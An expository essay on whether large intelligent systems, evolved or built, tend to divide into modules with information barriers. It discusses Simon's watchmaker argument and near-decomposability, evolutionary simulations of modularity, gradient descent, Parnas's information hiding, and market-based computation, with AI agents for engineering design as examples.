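# Whether large intelligent systems tend to divide into modules with information barriers between them

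## The claim, and what counts as a module or an information barrier

Modularity is the division of a system into parts that do most of their work internally and interact through a few narrow channels. Engineers build computers and large programs this way, and the organs of a body and the departments of a firm look similar. Some researchers think that any sufficiently capable intelligent system, whether evolved or built, will also consist of partly independent components that share only a little of the information they hold. Others expect capability to come from integration, with every part able to use everything the system has learned.

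The modular view has roots outside AI. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, pointed out that complex systems in physics, biology and society mostly consist of nested subsystems that interact only weakly with one another. He called such systems nearly decomposable. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, imagined large software systems as markets of objects that sell one another services and cannot read one another's contents. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, took a related view of advanced AI. He expects it to consist of many narrower services, some of which coordinate the rest, with no need for a single all-purpose agent.

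### A car designed two ways

Suppose an AI system has to design a car. An integrated system holds the whole design, including its costs, and can trace how any change affects the rest. In a divided system, one component designs the engine, another designs the body and a third keeps track of cost. The engine component receives a specification, such as a power output, a maximum weight and a space to fit into, and returns an engine with a weight, a price and a fuel consumption. The engine and body components never receive each other's drawings.

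The division makes each job smaller, but it can miss savings that depend on changing several parts together. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) explains that a lighter body allows a smaller and lighter powertrain with the same acceleration, so anyone who wants to take a lot of weight out of a car has to look at the whole vehicle. *Evaluating the Potential for Secondary Mass Savings in Vehicle Lightweighting* estimates these further savings with a statistical model of how the weight of each subsystem varies with the weight of the car. For every kilogram that engineers save directly, they can on average save another 0.95 kg elsewhere if they are still free to redesign every component, but only 0.12 kg if they have already locked four key subsystems out of thirteen.

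A locked part is more constrained than an uninformed one, because an engine component behind an interface could still respond if somebody revised its specification. But a specification that nobody revises has the same effect as a lock, so the figures give some idea of how much harm a division can do when it separates strongly coupled parts.

Both arrangements exist in working AI systems. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube for holding an artery open. The stent's geometry had about 1,650 adjustable values. The model kept its messages, results and reasoning in one session. Within 15 simulations it lowered the target measure of strain by 32%, largely by reshaping whole families of features together and leaving corrections to single features until the end.

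Jin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Aerodynamics-Aware Automotive Styling Design*, split the styling of a car among several agents. One group studies competing models and passes on design phrases and pictures. Another agent turns these into a realistic image, a third converts the image into a 3D point cloud, and the last predicts the car's drag from the points. The drag agent receives the shape but not the market research behind it. Xu and Feng (2025), in *Engineering.ai*, used a hierarchy instead, with a "Chief Engineer" agent coordinating specialists in aerodynamics, structures, acoustics and optimisation to design a drone wing.

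Even the stent project had an interface, though. A separate pipeline built, meshed and simulated every design, so the model never operated the simulation software. It submitted short files and got back a summary, along with the full data, which it could also analyse. Almost any system has an interface somewhere, so the claim that capable systems have modules is close to trivial unless we also say how much information the interfaces keep from passing between the parts, and how much the system would lose or gain if they let more through.

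### Modules, interfaces and barriers

A module is a part of a system whose elements interact much more with one another than with the rest of the system. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, and adds that modules are typically specialised, exchange information only when necessary, and can mostly work without the others. The definition doesn't require these additional properties, though modules often have them.

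Let $w_{ij}$ be the strength of the interaction between elements $i$ and $j$. A group of elements is a module to the extent that the average $w_{ij}$ inside the group exceeds the average between its members and everything else. There is no natural threshold, so modularity comes in degrees. Physical distance is only a rough guide to which elements form a module. Simon proposed identifying social groups by who interacts with whom, not by who lives near whom, and he noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances.

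An interface is the limited set of signals or requests through which a module deals with the rest of the system. For the engine component, it is the specification and the reply. An information barrier is any limit on what one part can learn from another. In an integrated system, by contrast, any part can use most of the information the others hold.

It is easy to assume that modules bring barriers with them, but they needn't. Salatiello writes a modular model in machine learning as

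$$f(x) = \phi(m_1(x), m_2(x), \ldots, m_M(x)),$$

where $x$ is the input, each $m_i$ is a module and $\phi$ combines their outputs. Every module in the formula receives the whole of $x$. He allows for modules that work on only a part of the input, but the formula doesn't require it. An engine component, a body component and a cost component that all had the complete blueprint in front of them would satisfy it perfectly well.

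Barriers also have a direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) separates encapsulation, a restriction on information flowing into a mechanism, from inaccessibility, a restriction on information flowing out. Its example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the measurement evidently doesn't affect the process that produces the appearance. In the car, the engine component might have no access to the body, while the cost component has access to every drawing of the engine.

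Specialisation is a separate property: a part is better at some tasks than at others, or the system reserves it for particular tasks. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book set off the modern debate about modules in the mind, listed both encapsulation and a restricted subject matter among the marks of a module, and gave encapsulation more weight. According to *Modularity in cognition*, evolutionary psychologists who call the mind modular mostly mean that it is functionally specialised, and their critics repeatedly miss this. The two sides can therefore agree about how a brain works and still disagree about whether it is modular. A brain region that responds mainly to faces is evidence of specialisation, but it takes a different experiment to show whether that region can use information stored in the rest of the brain.

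### Where barriers come from

There are three quite different reasons why the engine component might lack the shape of the body.

Communication may take up resources that a component needs for its own work. The full geometry of a car body takes a great many numbers to describe, and a component that has to read them all has less time and memory left to work on engines. The information is available, but for most purposes it isn't worth reading in full.

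An information barrier may exist because designers hid the details of a module. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) describes how a formal plan splits up the elements of a design and assigns them to modules. If the engine depends only on the specification, the body designers can redraw a door without asking anyone. This is called information hiding, and it can be purely a convention. A programmer can often read another module's source code, but her own code mustn't rely on what she finds there.

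In other cases, something enforces the limit. In the systems Miller and Drexler propose, the programming language or the operating system prevents one object from reading or altering the contents of another. They point out that a computer can make such a rule impossible to break, whereas a legal system can only penalise people who break it. A carmaker that buys engines from a competitor under a confidentiality agreement has the weaker, legal kind of barrier.

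One barrier can have all three sources at once. They can be told apart by imagining that moving and reading information took no time or effort. A barrier that existed only because communication was slow or difficult would disappear. A barrier that designers had added would remain as long as the system's maintainers wanted to change one part without checking all the others. An enforced barrier would remain until somebody with authority lifted it, and might well become stricter, since effortless copying makes leaks worse. Better hardware can therefore invalidate a prediction about AI that relies on communication being difficult, but probably not one that relies on distrust.

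### Language models and agents

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which hold information in their weights and their context. A language model is a neural network, and its weights are its very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, gradually changing the weights to reduce the error, and then train it further on tasks and on ratings of its answers. This is broadly end-to-end training, in which all the parts change together to improve the final output and no part has its own target. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The context is the text available to the model while it works, including its own earlier steps, and it holds all the information the model can use beyond what is in its weights.

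An agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, using tools and seeing the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \alpha_t, o_t).$$

The history $h_t$ begins with the description of the task. The model $\pi$ selects an action $\alpha_t$, such as a search or a command, based on this history. The environment $E$ then returns an observation $o_t$. The function $f$ appends the action and the observation to the history, which the model reads before its next step. For the stent, an action could be a new design file, and the observation could be the result of the simulation.

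A single-agent system runs one such loop in one running context, while a multi-agent system runs several, each with its own context, and the agents exchange messages. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a summary or a result to the next. Kim and colleagues stress that handoffs lose information, because a long history has to fit into a short message. Some multi-agent systems also have a shared memory that every agent can read, so the barriers between their agents may be quite low.

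### Hard cases

"Modular" is easy to confuse with "distributed" (running in several places), with "specialised" and with "multi-agent". Four cases pull the terms apart.

A company may run thousands of identical copies of one model on as many machines. This is a distributed system with no specialisation, since any copy can take any job. The copies have the same weights, so there is no barrier around anything they learned in training. But each has its own context, so what one copy found out recently is unavailable to the others unless something passes it on. Each copy is a module by the interaction test, with a barrier that covers only recent information. The copies are also a multi-agent system if they exchange messages about a common task, but if they just answer different customers, it's hard to see them as one system at all. One large model spread over several chips is also distributed,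 but it is still a single integrated model because the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly.

A mixture of experts is a neural network in which a learned router sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks. Drexler cites a translation system from 2017 with thousands of small "experts", all built alike, which learned during training to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning. The experts are clearly specialised, but there isn't much of a barrier between them, because they sit inside a larger network and share its other layers. An expert's input has usually passed through layers that mix in information from the surrounding text, and its output flows back into the shared layers. The experts send no messages to one another, and a model of this type running in one loop is a single agent.

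A firm with need-to-know rules has specialised staff and enforced information barriers, even if everybody works in the same building. Whether its departments are modules depends on how people actually interact. Simon said that the formal hierarchy of an organisation exists only on paper, and that the real organisation has many relations besides the lines of authority. If the engine and body engineers have lunch together every day, a chart of who talks to whom could show one cluster where the official chart has two boxes, and the need-to-know rule would then depend on the engineers' discretion.

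The last case is one model playing several roles in a single context. A user might instruct it to write first as the engine designer, then as the body designer, then as the accountant who criticises both. Kim and colleagues count this as a single agent because one model runs one sequential loop, even if it reflects on its own work. The roles may bring some specialisation, but there is no information barrier between them, because the model can still read the engine designer's text when it writes as the accountant. An instruction to ignore the earlier text may change what the model writes, but the text stays in the context. Running the same three roles in three separate contexts, with the same weights and instructions, does create barriers between them.

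### What "tend toward" can mean

The claim that intelligent systems tend toward modules with information barriers between them can mean at least three things: that such a structure performs best, that selection or training produces it, or that builders choose it. People often shift from one meaning to another when discussing the claim, but evidence for one may have no bearing on the other two.

To show that the structure performs best, one has to compare divided and integrated systems that are otherwise alike. Kim and colleagues are a good model of the method. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, 260 configurations in all, with the same tools, instructions and computing budgets throughout, and division helped on some tasks and did harm on others. Equal budgets are essential here. Five agents that beat one agent may only have shown that more computation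 beats less. (The stent result doesn't settle anything of this sort, impressive as it is, since its authors compared their agent with an industrial shape optimiser and other conventional methods and had no team of agents in the contest.)

Some of the success of modular networks in experiments presumably comes from what the experimenters knew about the task. Salatiello reports that these networks can become very good at recombining what they have learned, but only where the experimenters know how the task breaks up and can assign modules to the pieces. When the structure of the task is unknown, which is closer to real life, the modules often fail to specialise and give no consistent advantage. Whether a divided system is "best" also depends on the measure. It might score lower on its task but be much easier to repair or supervise, and whether that counts in its favour depends on who is judging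 it.

Evidence that selection or training produces modules has to come from systems that nobody designed to be modular. Salatiello sorts modularity in AI into three kinds: implicit (the layers and units that virtually every neural network has), emergent (structure that arises in training), and architectural (structure that somebody designed). Only the emergent kind bears directly on this reading. The mixture of experts is partly architectural and partly emergent, since its builders supplied the separate sub-networks and the router, and training settled only what each sub-network would do. A cleaner test is to train or evolve systems that start without modules, look for clusters afterwards, and check whether the clusters appear or disappear as one varies the task or the penalty on connections. Even a positive result wouldn't prove that modules improve performance. Evolution might arrive at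 modular forms because they are quicker to assemble, which is roughly what Simon thought.

The easiest reading to support is that builders choose modules, because one can look at what they build and ask them why. Baldwin and Clark say that modularising a design serves to make complexity manageable, let people work in parallel and leave room for an uncertain future. They do not list better product performance as a purpose. Jin and colleagues preferred a fixed sequence of agents to letting a language model coordinate everything, for reasons of stability, interpretability and the ability to scale the system up. Drexler himself, discussing AI systems for engineering design, calls the degree of integration among their components "a matter of convenience", with fault isolation and transparency among the considerations. It would help to know what builders do when their own limits ease. If designers,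 human or artificial, could keep a whole car in mind and still drew the same boundaries, limits on what they can keep in mind could hardly be the main reason for those boundaries.

A single product can fit one reading of the claim but not another. *Evaluating the Potential for Secondary Mass Savings in Vehicle Lightweighting* reports that carmakers design their most complex and expensive parts first and freeze those designs while work on the rest continues. Carmakers chose this division, although it leaves the car clearly heavier than redesigning everything together would. It may still be the right choice if a late change to the engine would cost more than the extra weight does.

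## Simon's argument from stepwise construction

A carmaker freezes parts of a design early because it can't settle everything at once. Simon argued that nature works under a similar constraint, because complex systems take time to form. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Complex systems form out of simpler parts, a few at a time.
2. Disturbances keep interrupting the process, and most unfinished assemblies then fall apart.
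3. Some intermediate assemblies are stable. They survive the interruptions and can become parts of something larger.
4. A system that forms through stable intermediates therefore forms much sooner than an equally large system without them.
5. Time is limited, so most of the complex systems that exist will have formed in this way and will consist of parts within parts.

Simon calls any such arrangement a hierarchy, whether or not one part commands the others. The process needs no designer, because parts can come together at random as long as only the stable combinations last. He concludes, "Among possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve." His claim is about what selection produces, and it doesn't depend on modules performing best.

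### The two watchmakers

Simon illustrates the argument with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current assembly, but he has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies per watch, while Tempus has to complete one.

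Suppose that each time either man adds a part, there is a 1% chance of an interruption. Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 4 times in 100,000 attempts. Hora gets through ten parts with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 9 times in 10. Tempus therefore needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. He also loses more work at each interruption, about 100 parts on average against Hora's 5. Simon multiplies the three ratios:

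$$\frac{1}{111}\times\frac{100}{5}\times\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{111}\times 20\times 20{,}000\;\approx\;3{,}600,$$

which he rounds to 4,000. Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

This shortcut is too generous to Hora. It charges him five parts for every attempt, although most of his attempts succeed and use ten. If $p$ is the chance of an interruption, a watchmaker has to add on average

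$$E_n=\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

parts to finish an assembly of $n$. By this count Tempus is about 2,000 times slower, which hardly changes the moral. The frequency of the phone calls matters far more:

| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus adds per watch | Parts Hora adds per watch | Tempus's work relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | about 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
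| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

If interruptions come less than about once every 5,000 parts, Tempus is faster, because Hora has to make 110 extra joins. Tempus would also be faster if he had a clamp to hold a half-finished watch together while he was on the phone. The argument therefore holds only if interruptions are fairly frequent and destroy unfinished work.

Simon didn't take the number seriously, because he thought his assumptions were unrealistic. He expected them to understate the advantage of subassemblies, since large assemblies are probably even harder to complete in one go than the model implies. He was interested in how the time grows with size. If every level joins about $s$ pieces, each level takes about equally long, and a system of $n$ elements needs only about $\log_s n$ levels. This presumably assumes that many subassemblies form at the same time, as molecules do, whereas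 a lone watchmaker has to make them one after another. Simon saw the same pattern in politics, noting that when Alexander died, his empire broke up into some of the major states he had built it from.

### Heat in a building

The watchmaker parable explains why a system might have subassemblies, but not why the subassemblies should interact weakly once they are in place. In a finished watch, a gear in one subassembly can drive a gear in another as firmly as it drives the gears in its own.

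Simon's explanation for the weak links comes from chemistry. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds, and they use these up in making molecules, so only weaker forces remain between molecules. He suggests that people are similarly limited, since a person can hold only one conversation at a time and can't have very many friends. The explanation is plausible where strong interactions exclude one another, but it doesn't obviously apply to a computer program, in which any number of routines can read the same variable.

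Simon illustrates the resulting structure, near-decomposability, with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, arranged in a square so that A1 adjoins B1 and A2 adjoins B2. Let $r_{ij}$ be the hourly rate at which heat flow pulls the temperature of cubicle $i$ toward that of cubicle $j$, per degree of difference. Some invented values would be:

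| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers lie in blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is small or zero. Each temperature follows

$$\frac{dT_i}{dt}=\sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j-T_i).$$

The cubicles in room A start at 28 and 20 degrees, and those in room B at 16 and 12. After three hours, the two cubicles in each room are within about two hundredths of a degree of each other, at 23.7 in A and 14.3 in B. The rooms take much longer to converge, and after a week they are at 19.2 and 18.8.

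Simon generalises this in two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, its behaviour depends on the others only in an aggregate way. In the example, averaging the equations over each room gives

$$\frac{d\bar T_A}{dt}=0.01\,(\bar T_B-\bar T_A),$$

and the individual cubicles have dropped out. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest.

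Near-decomposability matters more for information barriers than Simon's watchmaker parable does. If two parts of a system are nearly decomposable, each can work with only a summary of the other, so a barrier that lets only the summary through does almost no harm. But the system doesn't necessarily gain anything from the barrier either, because extra detail, such as another thermometer reading, would be redundant rather than damaging.

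### How many systems are like the building?

Simon concedes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, but he thinks they are common in nature. The evidence for this depends partly on how the modules are identified. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, notes that the interaction matrices of real systems often lack the neat blocks of the heat example, and proposes splitting a matrix by the strength of its links. Yang applies the method to trade among 139 industries in the Chinese province of Guangdong. At the strongest of five levels, 41 of the industries fall into 12 separate blocks. In Yang's calculation, a 10% rise in the price of farm products spreads to only 17 other industries before it becomes negligible. Simon would have predicted this, but Yang chose the boundaries between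 the five levels by trial and error until the hierarchy gave a satisfactory account of the problem, so someone studying a different problem might have drawn the modules differently.

Weak links may also have large effects. Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, calls the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic" because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. Heat flow is linear, so a coefficient of 0.01 always has a small effect over a few hours. In a system with thresholds, a faint signal from another module can be enough to cross one, and a summary that omits the signal will then be misleading.

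Simon himself raised a further doubt, that important systems which are complex without being hierarchical might largely escape our notice because analysing them would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. He left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical or see hierarchy because we can't understand anything else, though he thought his argument about evolution made the first explanation "at least half the truth". The doubt is a serious one for any survey of examples, including the organs, firms and programs that people usually cite in favour of modules.

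### Stability without subassemblies

In 1998 the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki attacked a different part of the argument. He was willing to grant Simon's requirement that evolution pass through stable intermediate stages, but denied that the stages have to be separate subassemblies. His counterexample was Stuart Kauffman's model of gene regulation, in which each gene is either on or off and switches according to a randomly assigned rule that depends on a few other genes. Such a network can settle into a stable pattern of activity even though it wasn't built from smaller stable networks. Evolution could then change it a little at a time, with the whole network stable at every stage.

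Zawidzki considers Kauffman's models at least as plausible as Simon's, and if he is right, complex evolved systems don't have to be decomposable. Simon's argument still supports a weaker claim, that systems with stable subassemblies form faster than those without any stable intermediates. But stable intermediates can be either separate pieces or successive versions of a whole, and the watchmaker parable doesn't show which kind leads to a complex system faster. Animals evolved from simpler working ancestors, but Tempus never has a small working watch that he can gradually turn into a large one.

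### Evolving networks under changing goals

Researchers can use simulated evolution to see what happens when selection modifies whole systems. A computer scores a population of random networks, copies the better ones more often, alters the copies at random and repeats this for thousands of generations. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used this method to evolve logic circuits and small neural networks. The neural networks had to recognise patterns on a "retina" four pixels wide and two high, where certain patterns counted as an object on the left half and others on the right.

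When the goal stayed fixed, such as reporting whether there was an object on the left *and* on the right, the networks solved the problem with tangled wiring. Kashtan and Alon then alternated this goal with reporting an object on the left *or* on the right. (For the circuits, they switched goals every 20 generations.) The two goals share their subproblems and differ only in how they combine the answers. When the goals alternated, the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that joined the results, and only the final part had to change when the goal switched. Evolution also found solutions faster. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), goals that changed at random didn't have this effect on structure, and modularity declines again once the goals stop varying.

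The usual measure of modularity in this work is

$$Q=\sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of connections in the network, $l_s$ the number inside module $s$, and $d_s$ the number of connection ends attached to its nodes. The second term is the share of connections that would fall inside the module by chance. A computer looks for the division into modules that makes $Q$ largest. Two equal halves with no link between them score 0.5.

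Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, ran a similar retina task 50 times under each condition. With a fixed goal and selection for performance alone, the best networks had a median modularity ($Q$) of 0.18 after 25,000 generations, and none of them kept the left and right inputs in separate modules. Adding a penalty on wiring, with the goal still fixed, raised $Q$ to 0.42. Changing the goal raised it to about the same level at best, and had a weaker effect when the changes were slow. They also searched for networks with perfect scores and found them at both high and low levels of modularity, which helps explain why selection for performance alone does not favor modules.

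The result under fixed goals is a problem for Simon's argument. Evolution in these simulations proceeds by small steps, every survivor is a working network, and time is limited, yet no modules appear until the experimenters add some further pressure. Small steps and viable intermediates evidently aren't enough to produce modules. Simon's mechanism requires pieces that form separately and join later, whereas mutation mostly alters a whole that already exists.

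It is also unclear how far the effect of changing goals extends. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced both the modules and the faster evolution in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, so the effect isn't limited to one program. But a 2022 attempt to repeat the neural-network experiment, using a simpler way of choosing parents, produced non-modular networks whether the goals were fixed or changing, across many mutation rates and population sizes. If the same two goals alternate often enough, evolution may find a non-modular network that is very good at switching between those two.

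Simulations of gene networks have also given mixed results. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, hosts and parasites evolved against each other with alternating targets, and modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes took part. *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) examined a standard test in which gene networks have to recover several target patterns after a disturbance. Modular networks arose under some versions of the algorithm but never took over the population. There were signs that stricter selection of the best performers held them back, possibly because the best networks early on weren't especially modular.

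Clune and colleagues cite evidence that bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks. They add that nobody knows how many natural environments change in the required way, with the subproblems staying the same, or whether they do so often enough.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

Neural networks in current AI systems mostly learn by gradient descent, and this fits Simon's premises badly. At each step the procedure works out how a small change in each weight $w$ would affect the error $L$, and then adjusts all the weights at once:

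$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The whole network is present from the start, so there is no assembly. Interruptions needn't do much harm either, because engineers can save the weights and resume from there. A half-trained network is a half-finished watch in a clamp.

Simon's remarks on problem solving come closer to how a network might learn. There, a partial result recognisable as progress plays the role of the stable subassembly. For example, if each dial of a faulty safe clicks at its correct setting, someone can find the settings one dial at a time. A network might likewise first learn whatever reduces the error on its own, then build on it. But later training steps can change anything that earlier steps produced, so a skill the network learned first needn't stay in a part of its own.

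The form of the updates may also matter. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared simulated mutations that add a random number to the strength of a connection with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. When mutations multiply, connections near zero tend to stay there, and modules form if the goal itself divides into separate groups of inputs and outputs. Adding lets weak connections drift away from zero, and it produced no modules except in special situations.

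Gradient descent also adds a correction to each weight, which might suggest that it won't produce modules, but the comparison is loose because the corrections, unlike random mutations, are aimed at reducing error. They also depend on the other weights. If a signal passes through two connections in a row, with combined strength $w_1w_2$, the correction to $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$. When both weights are near zero, both change slowly, which faintly resembles the multiplicative rule. The form of the update doesn't settle whether gradient descent produces modules, but *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found some modular structure in small image classifiers after a final phase that removed weights.

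In ordinary training, the examples change at every step, but the objective usually stays the same and examples of many different tasks are mixed together, whereas Kashtan and Alon alternated between goals. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* (2011) may be a closer biological comparison. It used a computer model of metabolism to compare networks that could survive in few or many chemical environments. The versatile networks were more modular, although nothing in the model selected for modularity, because highly modular networks are more numerous among those that can survive in many environments. If something similar held for neural networks, a broad range of tasks could favour modules without any change of goals over time. However, a metabolism needs extra pathways for each new nutrient, and these may have no counterpart in a network that can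 reuse the same weights for every task.

Simon's argument applies more directly when people build a network in stages. In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) gradually enlarged a modular recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself) while training it on a memory task. It learned faster, generalised better and withstood some kinds of disturbance better than an equivalent network without modules. It still performed well when they fixed the connections inside the modules and trained only those between them, much as Hora leaves a finished subassembly alone. But the experimenters, like Hora, supplied the modules, so the modules didn't have to emerge from training.

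## Information hiding and the limited knowledge of designers

When people supply the modules, as Hora did, they have to decide where the boundaries go. In the early 1970s most programmers put them between the steps of a computation. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, proposed instead that each module should hide one design decision from the other modules, so that somebody can reverse it later without changing the rest of the program.

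### Two ways to divide an indexing program

Parnas tried both rules on a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. It takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and prints every rotation of every line in alphabetical order. "Markets and Computation" also appears as "and Computation Markets" and as "Computation Markets and", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

The conventional design has five modules. One reads the lines into memory, another makes a table of where each rotation starts, a third sorts the table and a fourth prints the result, while a master control module runs them in order. The modules work directly on shared tables, so their programmers all have to follow the same formats.

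The alternative has six modules. A line-storage module holds the text, and the others can reach it only through functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r. A circular shifter offers a similar function for the rotations, and programmers who use it can't tell whether it stores the rotations or computes them on request. The other four modules handle input, alphabetizing, output and overall control.

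Parnas then listed five decisions that somebody might well want to revise, and traced each through both designs:

| Decision that changes | Modules to rewrite, division by steps | Modules to rewrite, division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | all 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each memory cell | all 5 | 1 |
| Keeping an index of the rotations instead of the rotations themselves | 3 | 1 |
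| Sorting everything once, in advance | at least 2 | 1 |

These counts come from reasoning about the designs, and Parnas picked the five decisions himself. His rule protects a program only against the changes its designers foresaw. But even without foresight, it reduces what programmers have to agree on before they can work separately. The conventional design requires them to agree on elaborate table formats, while the alternative requires little more than the names of some functions and their inputs.

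Parnas also pointed out that the two designs could produce the same running program and differ only in their source code and in who writes which part. He wanted the boundaries between modules to disappear when the program ran, because constant calls across them would slow it down. He proposed a tool that would insert the called routines directly into the code, much as modern compilers do. Information barriers of this kind help the people who write and revise a program. That benefit gives us no reason to expect barriers in a system that nobody revises piece by piece, such as the weights of a neural network.

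### Modules as options

Parnas was mainly concerned with how hard systems are to change. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, argue that being able to replace parts separately is also valuable because it lets designers swap early, inferior solutions for better ones. When decisions inside a module don't affect other modules, designers can try a new version and keep the old one if the new one is no better. Clark and Baldwin value this freedom the way financiers value an option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something.

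A short calculation shows where the value comes from. Suppose a redesign changes the value of a product by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the designers have to accept or reject the new version as a whole, they accept it only when the change is positive, and on average they gain

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

Now let the product consist of $n$ independent modules that contribute equally to the uncertainty. Each has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the designers can accept or reject each one separately, so they gain

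$$n\times 0.4\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}=0.4\,\sigma\sqrt{n}.$$

With 16 modules, the same round of redesign is worth four times as much, because the designers can keep a good new gearbox even if the new brakes are bad.

Clark and Baldwin subtract the cost of the experiments and of creating the modular architecture. They also account for how visible a module is to the others, because replacing a module that others depend on may require redesigning those too. All of these quantities are hard to estimate. An investor can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but most designs have no traded price from which to estimate $\sigma$. The calculation also assumes that the modules are independent, which they often aren't. For example, a lighter car body is worth more with a smaller engine, so designers who judge the two changes separately may reject both, even if making them together would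 be worthwhile.

### Property rights and prices inside a computer

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler apply the idea of limited knowledge to the running program as well as to the people who write it. As programs grew, they recall, bugs appeared because one part would change shared data that another part relied on. Encapsulation prevents this by keeping each object's data out of reach of the others. Miller and Drexler compare encapsulation to property rights. They rewrite a passage in which the economist Friedrich Hayek says that a protected sphere lets people make the fullest use of their knowledge, replacing the people with software objects. An object's programmer can plan using only local knowledge, because no other object will interfere with that object's contents.

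The parts still have to coordinate, and here the argument again follows Hayek. Knowledge of what people need and can supply is scattered among millions of them, and no planner could gather it all. A price summarizes the part of this knowledge that outsiders need. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it even if they don't know why it is scarce.

Miller and Drexler want software objects to pay for memory and processing time in the same way. Take an object that has computed a result and may need it again. Keeping the result is worthwhile if

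$$m < r\,c,$$

where $m$ is the rent for the memory per second, $r$ the expected number of requests per second and $c$ the cost of computing the result afresh. When other objects need more memory, the rent goes up, and the results least worth keeping are the first to go. This works without any message about who needed the memory or why.

Prices can't replace specifications, however, since a buyer can't tell from an engine's price whether it will fit in a particular car. Miller and Drexler use prices as an interface for the cost of resources, while the messages between objects determine what each object does.

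In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate so well, since managers mostly direct their staff rather than trade with them. Miller and Drexler draw on the economics of firms to answer that trading has overhead, because buyers and sellers have to find one another, negotiate, keep accounts and establish trust. A firm avoids much of this overhead internally, and because it is larger than any of its members, its trades with outsiders are large enough to justify it.

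By the same reasoning, parts of a computer system below a certain size should not trade with each other. A routine that adds two numbers would use far more processing time agreeing on a price than adding. Miller and Drexler expect small objects to form "firms" under central direction, medium-sized ones to keep accounts without negotiating, and only large ones to trade freely.

The best size for the islands changes with technology, since easier negotiation would shrink them and better central planning would enlarge them. Miller and Drexler attribute the lack of such markets in 1988 partly to the second effect. Better programming tools had let one person, or a few close collaborators, handle ever larger programs, so there was less need for cooperation among strangers. By the same logic, a more capable designer could do without some of the boundaries that people need.

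### Boundaries in the wrong place

A fixed interface rules out improvements that would require changing both sides at once. Parnas found a small example in his own preferred design, which specified the order in which the circular shifter supplies its rotations. This prevented anyone from building a shifter that produced them in alphabetical order, which would have left the alphabetiser with nothing to do. He called this a design error. The interface should have left the order unspecified.

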